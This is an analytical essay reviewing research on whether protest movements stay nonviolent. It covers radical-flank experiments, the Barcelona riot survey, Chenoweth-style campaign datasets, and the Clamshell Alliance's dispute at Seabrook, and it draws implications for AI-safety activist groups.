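If moderates benefit from a radical flank, they have a motive to condemn extremists in public and tolerate them in private, which gives outsiders a new reason to doubt the moderates. An official who knows about these experiments could reasonably give less weight to the condemnation and more to whether the group passed on a warning when it had one. However, the gain is small, and a group that expects police raids and cancelled meetings after an attack would be foolish to want it.

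Other experiments suggest that the gain isn't dependable. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two experiments using invented newspaper articles. In one, 485 participants read about a British university that was cutting back its sustainable catering, and a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the other, 455 participants read about fracking in the United States, and the radical flank instead reduced support for the radicals. In the American experiment, people who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics than people who didn't.

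Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week in November 2022 disrupting the M25 motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group. But awareness wasn't randomly assigned, so something else, such as an interest in climate news, could explain part of the link. The protest was also nonviolent, so the survey doesn't show whether a moderate group would gain support from an arson attack.

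Muñoz and Anduiza (2019) studied real violence in *If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd*. They were surveying 1,500 residents of Barcelona in May 2016 when police evicted squatters from a former bank. The protests that followed turned into riots, which continued at full intensity for four nights and injured dozens of protesters and police officers. The squat had links to the 15-M movement, a popular and generally nonviolent campaign against austerity that began in 2011, and one of the movement's local chapters had met there.

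Among people who gave an opinion, sympathy with 15-M fell from 65% before the riots to 55% afterwards. Muñoz and Anduiza put the drop at about 12 percentage points after adjusting for differences between the people interviewed before and after. They estimated each person's earlier view of the movement from their vote in the previous general election.

| Likely attitude before the riots | Sympathised before | Sympathised after | Adjusted change |
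|---|---|---|---|
| Core supporters | 92% | 90% | −6.8 points |
| Weak supporters | 67% | 51% | −15.5 points |
| Opponents | 41% | 27% | −13 points |
| Did not vote or cast a blank ballot | 60% | 26% | −15.5 points |

The figures in the last row are rough because few respondents belonged to that group. But the broad pattern is that committed members are the least likely to be put off, so a leader who judges public opinion by talking to them will underestimate the damage. The pattern also matters for credibility, because a leader who needs the weak supporters has much more to lose by tolerating violence than one who needs only the core supporters.

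The drop doesn't seem to have been immediate. Support was no lower among people interviewed in the two days after the riots began than among those interviewed in the two days before, and the loss is clear only in comparisons that cover five days or more on each side. The shorter comparisons involve fewer than 250 people, and the two shortest fewer than 100, so they may have been too small to detect a drop. If the delay is real, people may have been waiting to hear what politicians and journalists said about the riots, and a movement may have a few days in which its response could matter. Support had not recovered when the survey ended on 9 June.

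Muñoz and Anduiza can't separate the effects of the riots from those of the eviction, the police tactics and the politicians' reactions. But they found that support for unrelated movements stayed the same, so a general change of mood is an unlikely explanation.

The Barcelona survey can be reconciled with the experiments on radical flanks. Simpson and colleagues gave their two groups different names and described each separately, so participants could easily tell them apart. The Barcelona interviewers asked about a movement as a whole, and Muñoz and Anduiza doubt that the average citizen knows who is who within a movement. A peaceful group is therefore more likely to escape blame if the public already knows it by name. Most people have probably never heard of PauseAI or Stop AI and would have trouble saying how they differ.

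### Who gets called violent

People who read the same facts about a protest can disagree on whether it was violent. The political scientists Manekin and Mitts showed people in the United States and Israel news articles about protests, varying the protesters' ethnicity. *A Comment on Manekin & Mitts 2022* (Dollbaum, Borbáth and Dollbaum, 2023) summarises the results and tests how robust they are.

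Participants rated how violent the protest was on a scale from 0 to 10. Americans rated Black protesters 0.24 points higher than white protesters who did the same things. Israelis rated protesters of Ethiopian origin 0.43 points higher than white Jewish protesters, and Arab protesters 0.62 points higher. They also rated the need for police action almost a full point higher for Arab protesters. In a second experiment, some of the articles described protests against racism and others protests about layoffs. Americans again rated Black protesters as more violent, by 0.35 points.

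Dollbaum and colleagues confirmed the direction of these effects but found that some weakened when they changed how the data were adjusted. Survey researchers often give more weight to answers from groups that are underrepresented in their sample. Without this weighting, the American effects in the first experiment fell by about half and lost statistical significance, while the Israeli ones held. A more thorough adjustment weakened several results in both countries but reversed none. The bias therefore looks real, but it is small, and the evidence for it is stronger in Israel.

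The protesters' actions affected ratings much more than their identity did. In the first American experiment, white protesters who marched in the street received an average rating of about 2.8. Blocking traffic added roughly 0.3 points, and destroying police cars added 3.4. Ordinary readers seem closer to the judge in Martin Holladay's trial than to the philosophers who define violence as harm to people. They might be more lenient about a scratched missile silo than a wrecked police car, but a group whose pledge allows serious property damage should expect the public to think it allows violence.

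Edwards and Arnon's *More Than Reporting* describes similar experiments in the same two countries, but with a different result. Participants were no more likely to call a protest violent when the protesters came from a social group other than their own. They were, however, more willing to see the security forces punish those protesters, whether the article described a violent or a peaceful protest. Prejudice may therefore affect what people think protesters deserve even when it doesn't affect what they think happened. This is a serious problem for a movement that promises nonviolence, because correcting a false report that its members threw stones won't win over someone who already accepts that they were peaceful and wants them arrested anyway.

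These experiments leave out many protesters. *The Effect of Protesters’ Gender on Public Reactions to Protests* (2024) points out that earlier work of this kind had compared only white and non-white men. Activists who warn about AI may also face prejudices unrelated to ethnicity, such as the belief that they are cultists or cranks. The experiments on ethnicity can't show whether such beliefs make a peaceful march look violent.

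News coverage also affects how the public judges protesters. Edwards and Arnon note that many large protests include both a peaceful crowd and a few people fighting the police, so an editor must choose which to headline. Their participants read about either armed clashes or protesters forming a human chain and chanting. Those who read about clashes were much more likely to call the protest violent, and their support for rounding up and arresting protesters was at least 10 percent higher. Brown and Mourão (2021), in *Protest Coverage Matters*, found that readers supported a civil rights protest more when articles presented the protesters' case as a legitimate debate than when articles focused on rioting or confrontation.

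A movement has little control over how editors cover a march, but it can make it easier for journalists to report that the march was peaceful by giving them access, pictures and a spokesperson who answers quickly. It can also keep its own video in case anyone disputes what happened. These measures help only if the march was peaceful, since the footage would otherwise show that the group had lied.

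### Whether promises and disavowals help

Manekin and Mitts's second experiment also tested the effect of a promise of nonviolence. Some of the articles stated that the protesters were committed to nonviolence and others didn't, but all of them described a peaceful protest. The statement lowered the average rating of violence by about 0.24 points in the United States and 0.31 in Israel. This is more than theory predicts for cheap talk, but small on an 11-point range. Destroying police cars in the first experiment changed the rating by about 14 times as much.

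The promise made white protesters in the United States and Arab protesters in Israel seem less violent, but its effect for Black Americans and Israelis of Ethiopian origin was too small to distinguish from chance. This doesn't prove that the promise works less well for them, because one estimate can be statistically significant and another not, even when the two are close. If the difference is real, some of the groups that most need the public to believe they are peaceful gain least from saying so.

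In this experiment, the promise was accompanied by peaceful behaviour. A movement whose supporter has just attacked someone is in a much harder position, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that directly tests whether condemning or expelling the attacker restores trust. Simpson and colleagues suggest that a moderate group might gain support by publicly separating itself from a radical flank, and that opponents might cancel the gain by insisting that the two belong together, but they tested neither idea. Advice about disavowal therefore rests mostly on theory and individual cases.

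An experiment could fill the gap fairly cheaply. Participants would read about an attack by someone who had taken part in a movement's online forum. In one version the movement says nothing, and in another it condemns the attack. In a third it also shows that it expelled the attacker months earlier, and in a fourth an independent monitor confirms the expulsion. The researchers would then ask participants how likely the movement is to use violence in the next year, which measures credibility more directly than asking whether they like the movement. If the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule is right, silence should badly damage the movement's credibility, and a condemnation should do little more than prevent that damage. Proof of an earlier expulsion should make the movement more credible than a condemnation alone.

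The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two versions at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 1,570 people for each version, or almost 6,300 for all four. They would also need separate samples of activists, police officers and company staff, who may react quite differently from the public. A second interview a month later would show whether any recovery of trust lasted.

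### What a short article leaves out

James Ozden objects in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that experiments on extreme protest have every participant read about the protest. In real life, extreme actions usually get far more coverage than moderate ones, so they may have a larger total effect even if they persuade a smaller share of the people who hear about them. For example, a march that reached 100,000 people and won over 1% of them would gain 1,000 supporters, while a stunt that reached 5 million and won over 0.1% would gain 5,000.

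The argument works only if the stunt persuades more people than it repels. If it drives away 0.1% of those who hear about it, the extra coverage increases a small loss to 5,000 people. Coverage can also draw attention to an issue while damaging trust in the people who raised it. Someone who first hears about the risks of AI from a report of a firebombing may start to worry about both AI and the activists.

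A second objection is that reading about violence is very different from living with it. Participants in an online experiment can safely call a group violent, but people who live near a powerful armed group may be afraid to, or may blame its opponents for the disorder. The group can then avoid the loss of support that an experiment would predict. This is a good reason to be cautious about using these experiments to show that violence fails. The objection is less relevant to small groups in countries with effective police, because such groups could hardly frighten a whole public into silence. Fear can also keep people quiet without convincing them that the group is peaceful.

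Experiments also end too soon to capture much of what follows an attack. In most of them, participants answer questions within minutes of reading, before any trial, new law or second attack could change their minds. The Barcelona survey covered a little over two weeks after the riots began, but a movement that wants to negotiate a treaty has to keep the public's trust for years.

Polls that ask directly about support for violence can greatly overstate it, because few people approve of violence and even a small number of careless answers can inflate the result. Suppose that 2% of the public really approves of attacks on AI companies, and that 5% of respondents choose between yes and no at random. The poll will show 4.4% approval, more than twice the true figure. Respondents may also disagree about what counts as an attack, and some will be thinking of a smashed window. A useful poll would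 describe a specific act, include a question to detect respondents who aren't reading the questions, and repeat the same wording after each major incident.

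## Which campaigns stay nonviolent: comparisons across many cases

Campaigns last for months or years, so finding out which ones stay nonviolent requires comparing real cases. Most researchers use some version of a dataset the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan built for their 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*. It covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, of which 106 were mainly nonviolent. About 54% of the nonviolent campaigns fully succeeded, and Chenoweth and Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones.

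### What the datasets count

Chenoweth and Schock (2017), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, explain what the dataset counts as a campaign. A campaign is a series of connected public actions that pursue a political goal. Unlike a riot, it has recognisable leaders and can last from days to years. With few exceptions, the campaigns in the dataset aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Later versions of the dataset also require at least 1,000 participants.

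A campaign counts as nonviolent if it relies overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods and its leaders reject violence and urge restraint under provocation. In effect, a campaign can meet this definition even if some followers break their leaders' commitment to nonviolence. Armed groups were active in the same country during 48 of the 106 nonviolent campaigns. In 29 of those 48, the armed group came from within the campaign and killed at least one opponent.

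The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley objected in 2018 that many campaigns coded as nonviolent included riots. *Ticked off, but scared off?* similarly criticises researchers for concentrating on deliberate changes of strategy when disorganised violence is common. The data therefore can't show that successful campaigns won because of strict discipline, since many of them may not have had it.

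The success rates are also less certain than they look. Chenoweth and Stephan compared violent and nonviolent campaigns in eight statistical models, which adjusted for factors such as population and type of government. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the models and found that the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant in three of them. The most detailed of the other five used only 134 campaigns, because information was missing for the rest. In that model, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign usually made the advantage statistically insignificant.

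The data probably omit some failed nonviolent campaigns, because a peaceful movement that fades away may leave less of a record than a failed civil war. Dworschak cites a search by Fabrice Lehoucq that found 11 South American nonviolent campaigns missing from the data, only three of which had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the first version of the data had omitted some cases, but replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria. *Dilemma Actions Boost Nonviolent Campaign Success* (McClennen, Popovic and Wright, 2022) reports that fewer than 40% of the 320 nonviolent campaigns in a later version fully succeeded.

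Dworschak's results may mean that violent and nonviolent campaigns are about equally effective, and Dworschak does not conclude that violence works better. Even then, nonviolence would still be a good alternative to killing people. But if a group bases its promise of nonviolence on the claim that peaceful campaigns win twice as often as violent ones, its members have a reason to reconsider whenever someone revises the statistics.

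### Campaigns that want a policy

A movement that wants a treaty or a ban differs from most campaigns in these datasets because a government can grant its demand and stay in office, and so has less reason to fight to the end. The movement may also have lawful ways to pursue its goal, such as elections and courts. Chenoweth and Schock cite earlier research finding that no armed revolutionary challenge in a democracy had ever succeeded, and suggest that violence looks more extreme where people have other ways to be heard.

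Because of these differences, a movement that seeks a policy should find it easier to stay nonviolent. But its goal may be harder to reach in other ways. A dictator can resign in an afternoon, while a worldwide halt to AI development would need several governments to agree, and the campaign for it could go on for decades without clearly winning or losing.

The datasets also leave out most small groups, because they have a threshold of 1,000 participants. A hunger strike by a few people outside a company's offices falls far below that. If one supporter of a large peaceful campaign attacked someone at home, the campaign would still count as nonviolent. The data are therefore better evidence about crowds and organisations than about the lone attacker an AI company might fear most.

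### When protests turn violent

Pinckney (2015) studied individual actions, such as marches and strikes, in 14 countries between 1991 and 2012, leaving out periods of democratic rule. He assumes that a protester stays peaceful if peaceful action is worth more to her than violence. The worth of each is the satisfaction she gets from it, minus the repression she expects, plus any approval or minus any punishment she expects from her own campaign.

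Protesters are usually safer if they stay peaceful. Governments in Pinckney's data repressed 12% of nonviolent actions and almost 70% of those that were partly or wholly violent. But the more often a government represses peaceful protests, the less a protester gains by staying peaceful. The next action had about a 98% chance of staying nonviolent when the government had repressed none of the last 25 nonviolent actions, and a 79% chance when it had repressed all 25.

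The difference grows over a series of protests. If outcomes were independent, a campaign would have an 82% chance of completing ten actions without violence at the first rate and a 9% chance at the second.

Ives and Lewis (2020), in *From Rallies to Riots*, found a similar pattern in more than 6,000 protests that began peacefully across Africa from 2000 to 2015. They counted both injuries and property damage as violence. According to Peace Science Digest's *Why Do Some Protests Escalate to Violence?*, the chance that a protest turned violent was 11% if the authorities had last repressed a protest in the same district six months earlier, 17% if a month earlier, 20% if a week earlier and 25% if a day earlier. Ives and Lewis think repression narrows the difference in risk between peaceful and violent protest, which attracts people already inclined towards violence.

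The two studies disagree about how quickly this happens. Pinckney found no clear effect when he looked only at whether the government had repressed the most recent action. He therefore thinks protesters respond to a sustained pattern of repression, and that organisers may have weeks or months to adjust. But he counted actions across a whole country, and a crackdown in one city could anger people there without affecting a march elsewhere. Organisers may not have that long if police have just used tear gas in their own district.

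Pinckney's results on goals are more encouraging for movements that want a policy. Actions by campaigns for regime change or secession were 22% less likely to stay nonviolent than actions by campaigns with more moderate aims. Governments also repressed the revolutionary campaigns more often, but this did not fully explain the difference. Pinckney suggests that people with extreme goals may feel they need extreme methods. If so, a member who believes everyone is about to die may behave more like a revolutionary than a reformer, even if she only wants a new law.

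### When whole campaigns escalate

Ryckman found in *A Turn to Violence* that nearly 20% of the nonviolent campaigns active between 1945 and 2006 adopted violence as their main method at some point. Isolated acts such as stone-throwing don't count as this change.

Ryckman argues that escalation to violence usually requires people who are already organised to fight, because ordinary demonstrators have neither the weapons nor the training. It also becomes more likely when peaceful methods achieve nothing. Moderates tend to leave first, and those who remain are more committed and often more radical. In Northern Ireland, the civil rights movement had won little and the Irish Republican Army was available to take over.

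Her results fit this account. For a campaign with an armed group attached and no concessions won, the estimated chance of escalating in the following year was 18.4%, with an uncertainty range of about 7% to 29%. If the risk stayed at 18.4% for three years, the campaign would have a 46% chance of escalating over that period. Having an armed group made much less difference to campaigns that had won major concessions. These estimates rest on only 25 cases of escalation, so their exact size is doubtful.

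Ryckman and Pinckney appear to contradict each other on concessions. Ryckman found that they reduced the risk of escalation, while Pinckney found that they made violence more likely. In Pinckney's study, the chance that an action stayed nonviolent was almost 40% lower in campaigns that had recently won the most concessions than in those that had recently won none. He suggests that success makes leaders careless about discipline, or that it satisfies moderates and leaves radicals freer to act.

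Both could be right, because a campaign that is winning has little reason to start a war, but a concession may still provoke people who think it is too small. Pinckney's result also depends on rare events, since governments made concessions after only 2.5% of nonviolent actions. In his case studies, concessions won several years earlier were associated with better discipline, perhaps because people had learned that peaceful protest could work. A movement that wins its first legislative hearing should probably keep using its marshals and moderators.

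The two also differ on repression, which had no clear effect in Ryckman's analysis. About 90% of the campaigns faced some repression, so its presence does little to distinguish those that escalated from those that did not. Repression may start many fights with the police without causing a campaign to adopt violence as its strategy.

*Accounting for numbers* (Dahl, Gates and colleagues, 2021) reports that fewer than 10% of campaigns in independent states, counting both violent and nonviolent ones, changed strategy. In many of those cases a new organisation had taken over, and individual organisations changed their methods even less often. An official therefore has more reason to trust a promise made by an established group than one made on behalf of a whole movement, and should watch for new groups that have made no such promise.

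### Campaigns with an armed flank

Chenoweth and Schock also compared the success of nonviolent campaigns with and without armed groups alongside them.

| Armed group during the campaign | Campaigns | Fully succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 35 (60%) |
| Any | 48 | 22 (46%) |
| From within the campaign | 29 | 12 (41%) |
| Separate from the campaign | 19 | 10 (53%) |

The difference between 60% and 46% could easily be due to chance. With so few campaigns, the figures are compatible with an armed flank doing anything from raising the success rate by about 4 percentage points to lowering it by about 33. The gap is larger when the armed group came from within the campaign, but it did not hold up when Chenoweth and Schock adjusted for other differences. They found no support for the idea that armed flanks generally help.

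Campaigns with an armed flank had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for those without one, after adjusting for the country's population. Ordinary people may stay away when protest becomes more dangerous. But low turnout could also lead some supporters to take up arms.

The averages may hide opposite effects. Chenoweth and Schock judge that armed groups seriously damaged the 1988 uprising in Burma and the campaign against apartheid in South Africa between 1952 and 1961. They judge that armed groups both helped and harmed the successful campaigns in the Philippines in the 1980s and in South Africa from 1983 to 1994.

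Chenoweth and Schock also describe an older study that more closely fits a movement seeking a policy. William Gamson examined 53 American groups that challenged the existing order between 1800 and 1945, and found that less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when more militant ones were pursuing the same interests. Given this finding and the small, unreliable gains in opinion experiments, a moderate group has little reason to secretly tolerate violent allies.

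### Whether nonviolence causes the success

Campaigns that choose nonviolence may have had better prospects from the start. Dahl and colleagues, like Yao, assume that peaceful protest depends more on having many participants than violence does. If so, groups that expect a large turnout will prefer nonviolence, and some that don't will prefer violence.

An invented example shows how misleading the success rates could be. Suppose that 100 popular groups each have a 60% chance of winning and 100 unpopular groups each have a 20% chance, whatever methods they use. If 80 of the popular groups and 20 of the unpopular ones choose nonviolence, then on average 52 of the 100 nonviolent groups will win, compared with 28 of the 100 violent ones. Nonviolence appears almost twice as successful, although the choice of method makes no difference in this example.

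This argument is uncomfortable for small movements because it implies that violence may look like the better option to a group that can't attract a crowd. Dahl and colleagues mention a Greek terrorist organisation with about 20 active members that, by one estimate, cut foreign investment and tourism revenue by about 12%. But a group that can damage an economy can't necessarily obtain a treaty. A movement that warns of a danger to everyone also has a much larger potential audience than a campaign for the independence of a small region, so it has more to gain by winning people over and more to lose by frightening them.

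The research on discipline has the same problem. Groups that train their members may attract calmer people, and police may treat well-organised marches more gently. A movement could learn more by choosing at random which local chapters to train first and then comparing the chapters' protests.

### Which kinds of organisation have support

Pinckney supplemented his statistics with case studies of the uprisings in Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. Georgia's protesters were almost entirely peaceful, Serbia's were mostly so, and Kyrgyzstan's fought pitched battles with the police and government supporters. Three cases can't settle much, but they cover features that the larger datasets measure badly or not at all.

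| Feature | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A clear organiser for each protest | 12.6% of organised African protests turned violent, compared with 20.8% of spontaneous ones | Moderate |
| No armed group attached | Lower risk that the whole campaign escalates | Moderate, from few cases |
| Room for open disagreement | Actions 28% more likely to stay nonviolent in Pinckney's data | Some, but unexpected |
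| Consistent appeals for nonviolence | Strongest in Georgia, weakest in Kyrgyzstan | Suggestive |
| Thorough training | Extensive in Serbia and Georgia, limited in Kyrgyzstan | Suggestive |
| Penalties for violence | Mild in Serbia, absent in Kyrgyzstan | Weak |
| Selective membership | Serbia's trained activists stayed calm under repression, but later crowds did not | Weak |
| Diverse membership | No clear effect in either Pinckney's or Ryckman's data | Little or none |

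Tactics also seem to have mattered. Violence in Serbia and Kyrgyzstan broke out mainly where protesters tried to seize and hold buildings, while Georgian protesters usually withdrew when a confrontation seemed likely. Pinckney's statistics show no clear difference between confrontational tactics and others, so this evidence too is only suggestive. Still, a group that blockades offices could reduce the risk by deciding beforehand when it will leave.

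The hardest result to interpret is Pinckney's finding that a centralised hierarchy made actions 35% less likely to stay nonviolent. Many scholars had expected strong central leadership to make campaigns more disciplined, because leaders can punish violence. Pinckney suggests that people take more responsibility for a campaign when they have a say in it, and that disagreements members can't voice may lead to violence.

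This doesn't necessarily conflict with Ives and Lewis's finding that organised protests are less likely to turn violent. They counted a protest as organised if it had any identifiable leadership or organisation, which a movement can have without one person commanding everything. The South African student protests of October 2015 had well-known leaders but no central organisation. After police made arrests and used stun grenades and rubber bullets, small groups of students began burning things and attacking people. Ives and Lewis attribute this to poor organisation and the serious risks of staying peaceful, rather than to any plan.

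Strong leadership helps keep a campaign peaceful only if the leaders themselves are committed to nonviolence. Kyrgyzstan's opposition may have had the firmest structure of Pinckney's three cases, but its leaders generally intended to stay peaceful only until the government used force. Outsiders judging whether a group will keep its promise of nonviolence should therefore ask what its leaders have told members to do if the police attack them.

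## The anti-nuclear movement

The Clamshell Alliance had a written rule that members should sit down if anyone confronted them at the Seabrook nuclear site in April 1977. The large datasets don't record rules like this, or the argument that broke out two years later over whether members could cut a fence. Case histories can follow such an argument from one meeting to the next, but they can't show how often groups keep promises of nonviolence, because people tend to write about the groups that became famous, and many of the writers took part in the protests they describe.

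### Rules and training at Seabrook

The Clamshell Alliance formed in July 1976 to stop the construction of two reactors on the New Hampshire coast. Downey attended its meetings, interviewed members and collected its papers for *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (1986). The alliance's model was the protest at Wyhl in West Germany, where 28,000 people forced their way onto the site of a planned nuclear plant in 1975. Their occupation lasted more than a year and led to the plant's cancellation. The alliance's first two occupations, in August 1976, ended in 18 and 180 arrests.

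Before the third occupation of the Seabrook nuclear plant site, on 30 April 1977, everyone who meant to enter had to attend five to seven hours of training and then join an affinity group, a team of eight to fifteen people who camped, marched and made decisions together. Each team included a medic, a spokesperson and someone who looked out for disrupters, according to the Clamshell Alliance's *Seabrook*. About 2,000 people took part, so between 130 and 250 of them would have been watching for trouble among people they knew.

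A supplement to the handbook listed nine rules, which banned property damage, breaking through police lines, running, moving about after dark, and drugs and alcohol. The supplement also stated that nobody could change the rules during the occupation, so the decision was not left to frightened people facing police.

The training came largely from the Movement for a New Society, a network of activist collectives that grew out of a Quaker group in 1971 and was based mainly in Philadelphia. Its courses lasted from a day to a year. According to *Movement for a New Society and Contemporary Anarchism* (Cornell, 2020), the network's trainers toured New England in early 1977 and encouraged the anti-nuclear movement to organise in affinity groups, each of which sent a spokesperson to a council. The network had learned about these councils from a Swedish organiser who had used them to block highway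 construction. According to the network's website, about fifty of its members and trainers were among those arrested at Seabrook.

The network combined the two traditions of nonviolence. Its Quaker founders opposed violence on principle, and *Change Agent*, an essay critical of Gene Sharp, credits the network with spreading his strategic theory through the protest movements of the 1970s and 1980s. A trainee could therefore follow the Clamshell rules because she thought violence was wrong or because she thought they would stop the plant. Nobody could have told which reason she had in 1977, when the rules seemed to be working.

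Some of the best evidence that the alliance meant its promise of nonviolence comes from a hostile critic, Rudy Perkins. In a letter that the anarchist paper Fifth Estate printed as *Did Pacifists Block Militant Action?* (1977), he complained that trainees role-played handing fence-cutters over to the police. Organisers also encouraged people with cameras to photograph anyone who behaved provocatively. When Perkins's group asked to join the occupation without the training, the organisers refused it legal help, information and a say in decisions. Harvey Wasserman, the alliance's national spokesman, later confirmed at a public meeting that the alliance had excluded groups and cooperated with the police.

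Perkins meant this as an accusation, but it should have reassured the police, because an unrestrained group would have wanted people like him. The alliance lost committed supporters by turning them away before the occupation, when it had no attack to apologise for. It also gave its plans to the police, the National Guard and the company in advance.

Officials were not reassured, and days before the occupation Governor Meldrim Thomson called it "nothing but a cover for terrorist activity". The Clamshell Alliance later obtained state police documents, and its *Corporate and Government Surveillance of the Clamshell* reports that the charge came from the U.S. Labor Party, a small right-wing organisation led by Lyndon LaRouche. Time's *The Siege of Seabrook* reports that the occupiers greeted Thomson politely when he flew to the site to tell them to leave. A few went limp and made the police carry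 them, but most picked up their packs and boarded the waiting buses.

The police arrested 1,414 people. Most refused to pay bail of up to $500, and the state held many of them in National Guard armories for about two weeks before it gave in and released them. Andrew Cornell writes that the occupation took place without violence or injury. Yet the protesters could feel that their restraint had gained them little. The Harvard Crimson's *Support the Clamshell* points out that Thomson had promised not to arrest anyone who stayed outside the restricted part of the site, but that people who stayed outside it were arrested anyway.

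It is hard to tell what the state concluded from all this. Surveillance increased, and a state police informant joined a local Clamshell group. After the police arrested the group's members, the informant sat in on their meetings with their lawyers. But in 1978 the state offered the alliance the site itself for a legal three-day rally, which it would be very unlikely to do for people it believed to be terrorists. The state also wanted to avoid the expense of another mass arrest, so the offer is limited evidence of what it believed.

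More than 5,000 people had trained for the 1978 occupation, and local landowners who had supported the alliance also grew frightened as the date approached. The alliance blames scare stories from the press and the authorities, which probably did have an effect. But the orderly conduct of 2,000 people at an earlier occupation may not have reassured landowners who expected several times as many on their land, most of them strangers.

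### The split over cutting the fence

The alliance had never settled its view of property damage. Some of its founders had campaigned against another planned plant, in Montague, Massachusetts, where one of them toppled a weather tower in 1974 and turned himself in. The alliance's founding statement promised nonviolent means that "put life before property". A reader could take that as permission to damage a fence, though the 1977 rules plainly forbade it.

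The dispute began when the state offered the alliance a legal rally. The alliance made decisions by consensus, so a single member with a serious objection could block a decision, and each one took at least two months. The offer came too late for this process, so the coordinating committee accepted it on everyone's behalf. More than 20,000 people attended the rally in June 1978, but construction continued and many members felt betrayed.

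If Perkins is right, the same committee had done something similar before the 1977 occupation, when it overruled a large majority on another committee who wanted to admit people without training. If so, the alliance's discipline came partly from the willingness of a few people to overrule the rest. When they did it again in 1978, they lost the trust of members who believed that nobody in the alliance should have that power. Pinckney's statistics suggest that central control damages discipline, and this may be one way it does so, although the damage here took a year to appear.

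At a congress in January 1979, none of the 55 proposals passed. In March, after an exhausting weekend, the alliance agreed by consensus to accept a 90% majority when it could not reach full agreement. In June some members proposed an occupation in which people would cut the fence and wear helmets and gas masks. Others replied that cutting a fence was violent and that the equipment would provoke the police, and neither side had enough votes.

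Under a 90% rule, slightly more than a tenth of the members can block any attempt to weaken a promise, but they can't keep the others from leaving. The members who wanted to cut the fence formed the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which needed only a 75% majority to make decisions. The alliance agreed to endorse their occupation as long as the new group sponsored it.

That endorsement lost the alliance much of what it might have gained from the split. On the eve of the October 1979 occupation, the alliance's Boston office was handing out gas masks, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Weekend at Seabrook*. Before the second attempt in May 1980, a Clamshell convention took no official position on it, though one Boston member said the results of the weekend pointed towards support. An official could reasonably have treated the alliance and the Coalition as a single movement.

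| Event | Plan for the fence | Participants | Arrests | Police response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 1977 occupation | Leave it alone | About 2,000 | 1,414 | Orderly arrests |
| June 1978 legal rally | None needed | Over 20,000 | Not the aim | State had offered the site |
| October 1979 occupation attempt | Cut it | 2,500 to 3,000 | Accounts range from none to dozens | Mace, tear gas, water cannon, clubs |
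| May 1980 occupation attempt | Cut it | 1,500 to 1,800 at first | About 40 | Mace, pepper gas, fire hoses, nightsticks, guard dogs |

The Coalition still promised nonviolence. The Harvard Crimson's *STOP Seabrook Oct 6* (1979), a call for people to join, advertised a "mass nonviolent occupation". Its organisers later described their tactics as "violence against property, not people", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Clamshell Coalition Agrees on Tactics*. A group that calls its own conduct "violence" gives critics grounds to call it violent, even if it means only damage to a fence.

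The protesters seem mostly to have kept their promise of nonviolence towards people. *A Weekend at Seabrook*, a first-hand account, describes them running up to snip at the fence and retreating from Mace while a construction worker threw bricks at them. When the police came out from behind the fence, the protesters wondered whether rushing past them would be nonviolent, and backed off. Their training had left them very reluctant to touch a policeman but with no agreed answer about anything else. As protesters gathered in May 1980, a rock hit a security guard on the head. The news agency report, which the Michigan Daily ran as *Anti-nuke coalition prepares Seabrook protest* (1980), did not name a thrower. A crowd that anyone can join has no good way to show that the thrower wasn't one of its members.

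The Coalition also gave up the evidence it had provided by accepting arrest. One member, Jamie Factor, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Antinuclear coalition set for fresh assault on Seabrook* that members felt strongly enough to go to jail but didn't want to, because jail would not stop the plant. This is sensible as a tactic, but the people who boarded the buses in 1977 had shown the public that they would answer for what they did, and people who resist arrest, however gently, show the opposite. State officials said the issue was no longer nuclear power but the protection of private property, and the governor declared a civil emergency.

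Cutting the fence may well have contributed to the police violence and driven people away, but the table covers only one plant and one sequence of events, so it cannot separate this from other causes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook anti-nuclear protest* reports that some supporters could not condone storming the site when the police were likely to react violently. But by 1979 the authorities also knew what a burden mass arrests were, and many in the alliance believed the authorities would never let occupiers onto the site again, however peaceful they were. Turnout was also low before the fence was cut. Only several hundred people came to the alliance's own rally in June 1979, months earlier.

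Two scholars disagree about why the alliance chose nonviolence, and the reason affects how long such a promise should last. Steven Barkan argued in 1979 that the group was too small to disrupt the plant by itself, so it chose methods that would win the public support it needed. Downey thinks the commitment to nonviolence came first and explains why the alliance posed little threat, since twenty thousand people willing to use bombs could have caused enormous disruption. Members saw nuclear power as a way for government and industry to dominate ordinary people, and they thought a violent movement would dominate people too.

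Barkan's account implies that outsiders should expect a promise of nonviolence to weaken once members think public support is unobtainable or no longer worth having. Downey's implies that the promise should survive failure, because violence would make the members into what they opposed. The Coalition is a fair test because it failed twice and had less and less public support to lose. It abandoned the rule about property and the custom of accepting arrest, but it would not reject nonviolence altogether, and by early 1982 it had stopped meeting. Downey's explanation fits this better, though a group with more money or angrier members might have ended differently.

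Neither faction stopped the plant, although it opened with only one of its two planned reactors. WCVB's *25 years later, Seabrook remains pivotal in nuclear debate* (2015) reports that the company scrapped the second when it was a quarter built, and that the first had cost $6.2 billion by 1990, though the original estimate for both was under $1 billion. In 1980 a company spokesman admitted that the company was more worried about finance than demonstrations. Local activists kept protesting under the Clamshell name through the 1980s. In 1989 they avoided the old quarrel over cutting the fence by climbing it on hinged ladders, and the police arrested more than a thousand of them.

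### The Abalone Alliance

The Clamshell rules spread quickly, with about three dozen similar groups forming within a year of the 1977 occupation. The most successful was probably the Abalone Alliance, which opposed the Diablo Canyon power station in California. In *Political Protest and Cultural Revolution*, Epstein treats the two alliances as the start of a tradition of direct action that campaigns for peace, feminism and conservation later took up. She writes partly as an insider, having been jailed with about a thousand others for blocking the road to a nuclear weapons laboratory.

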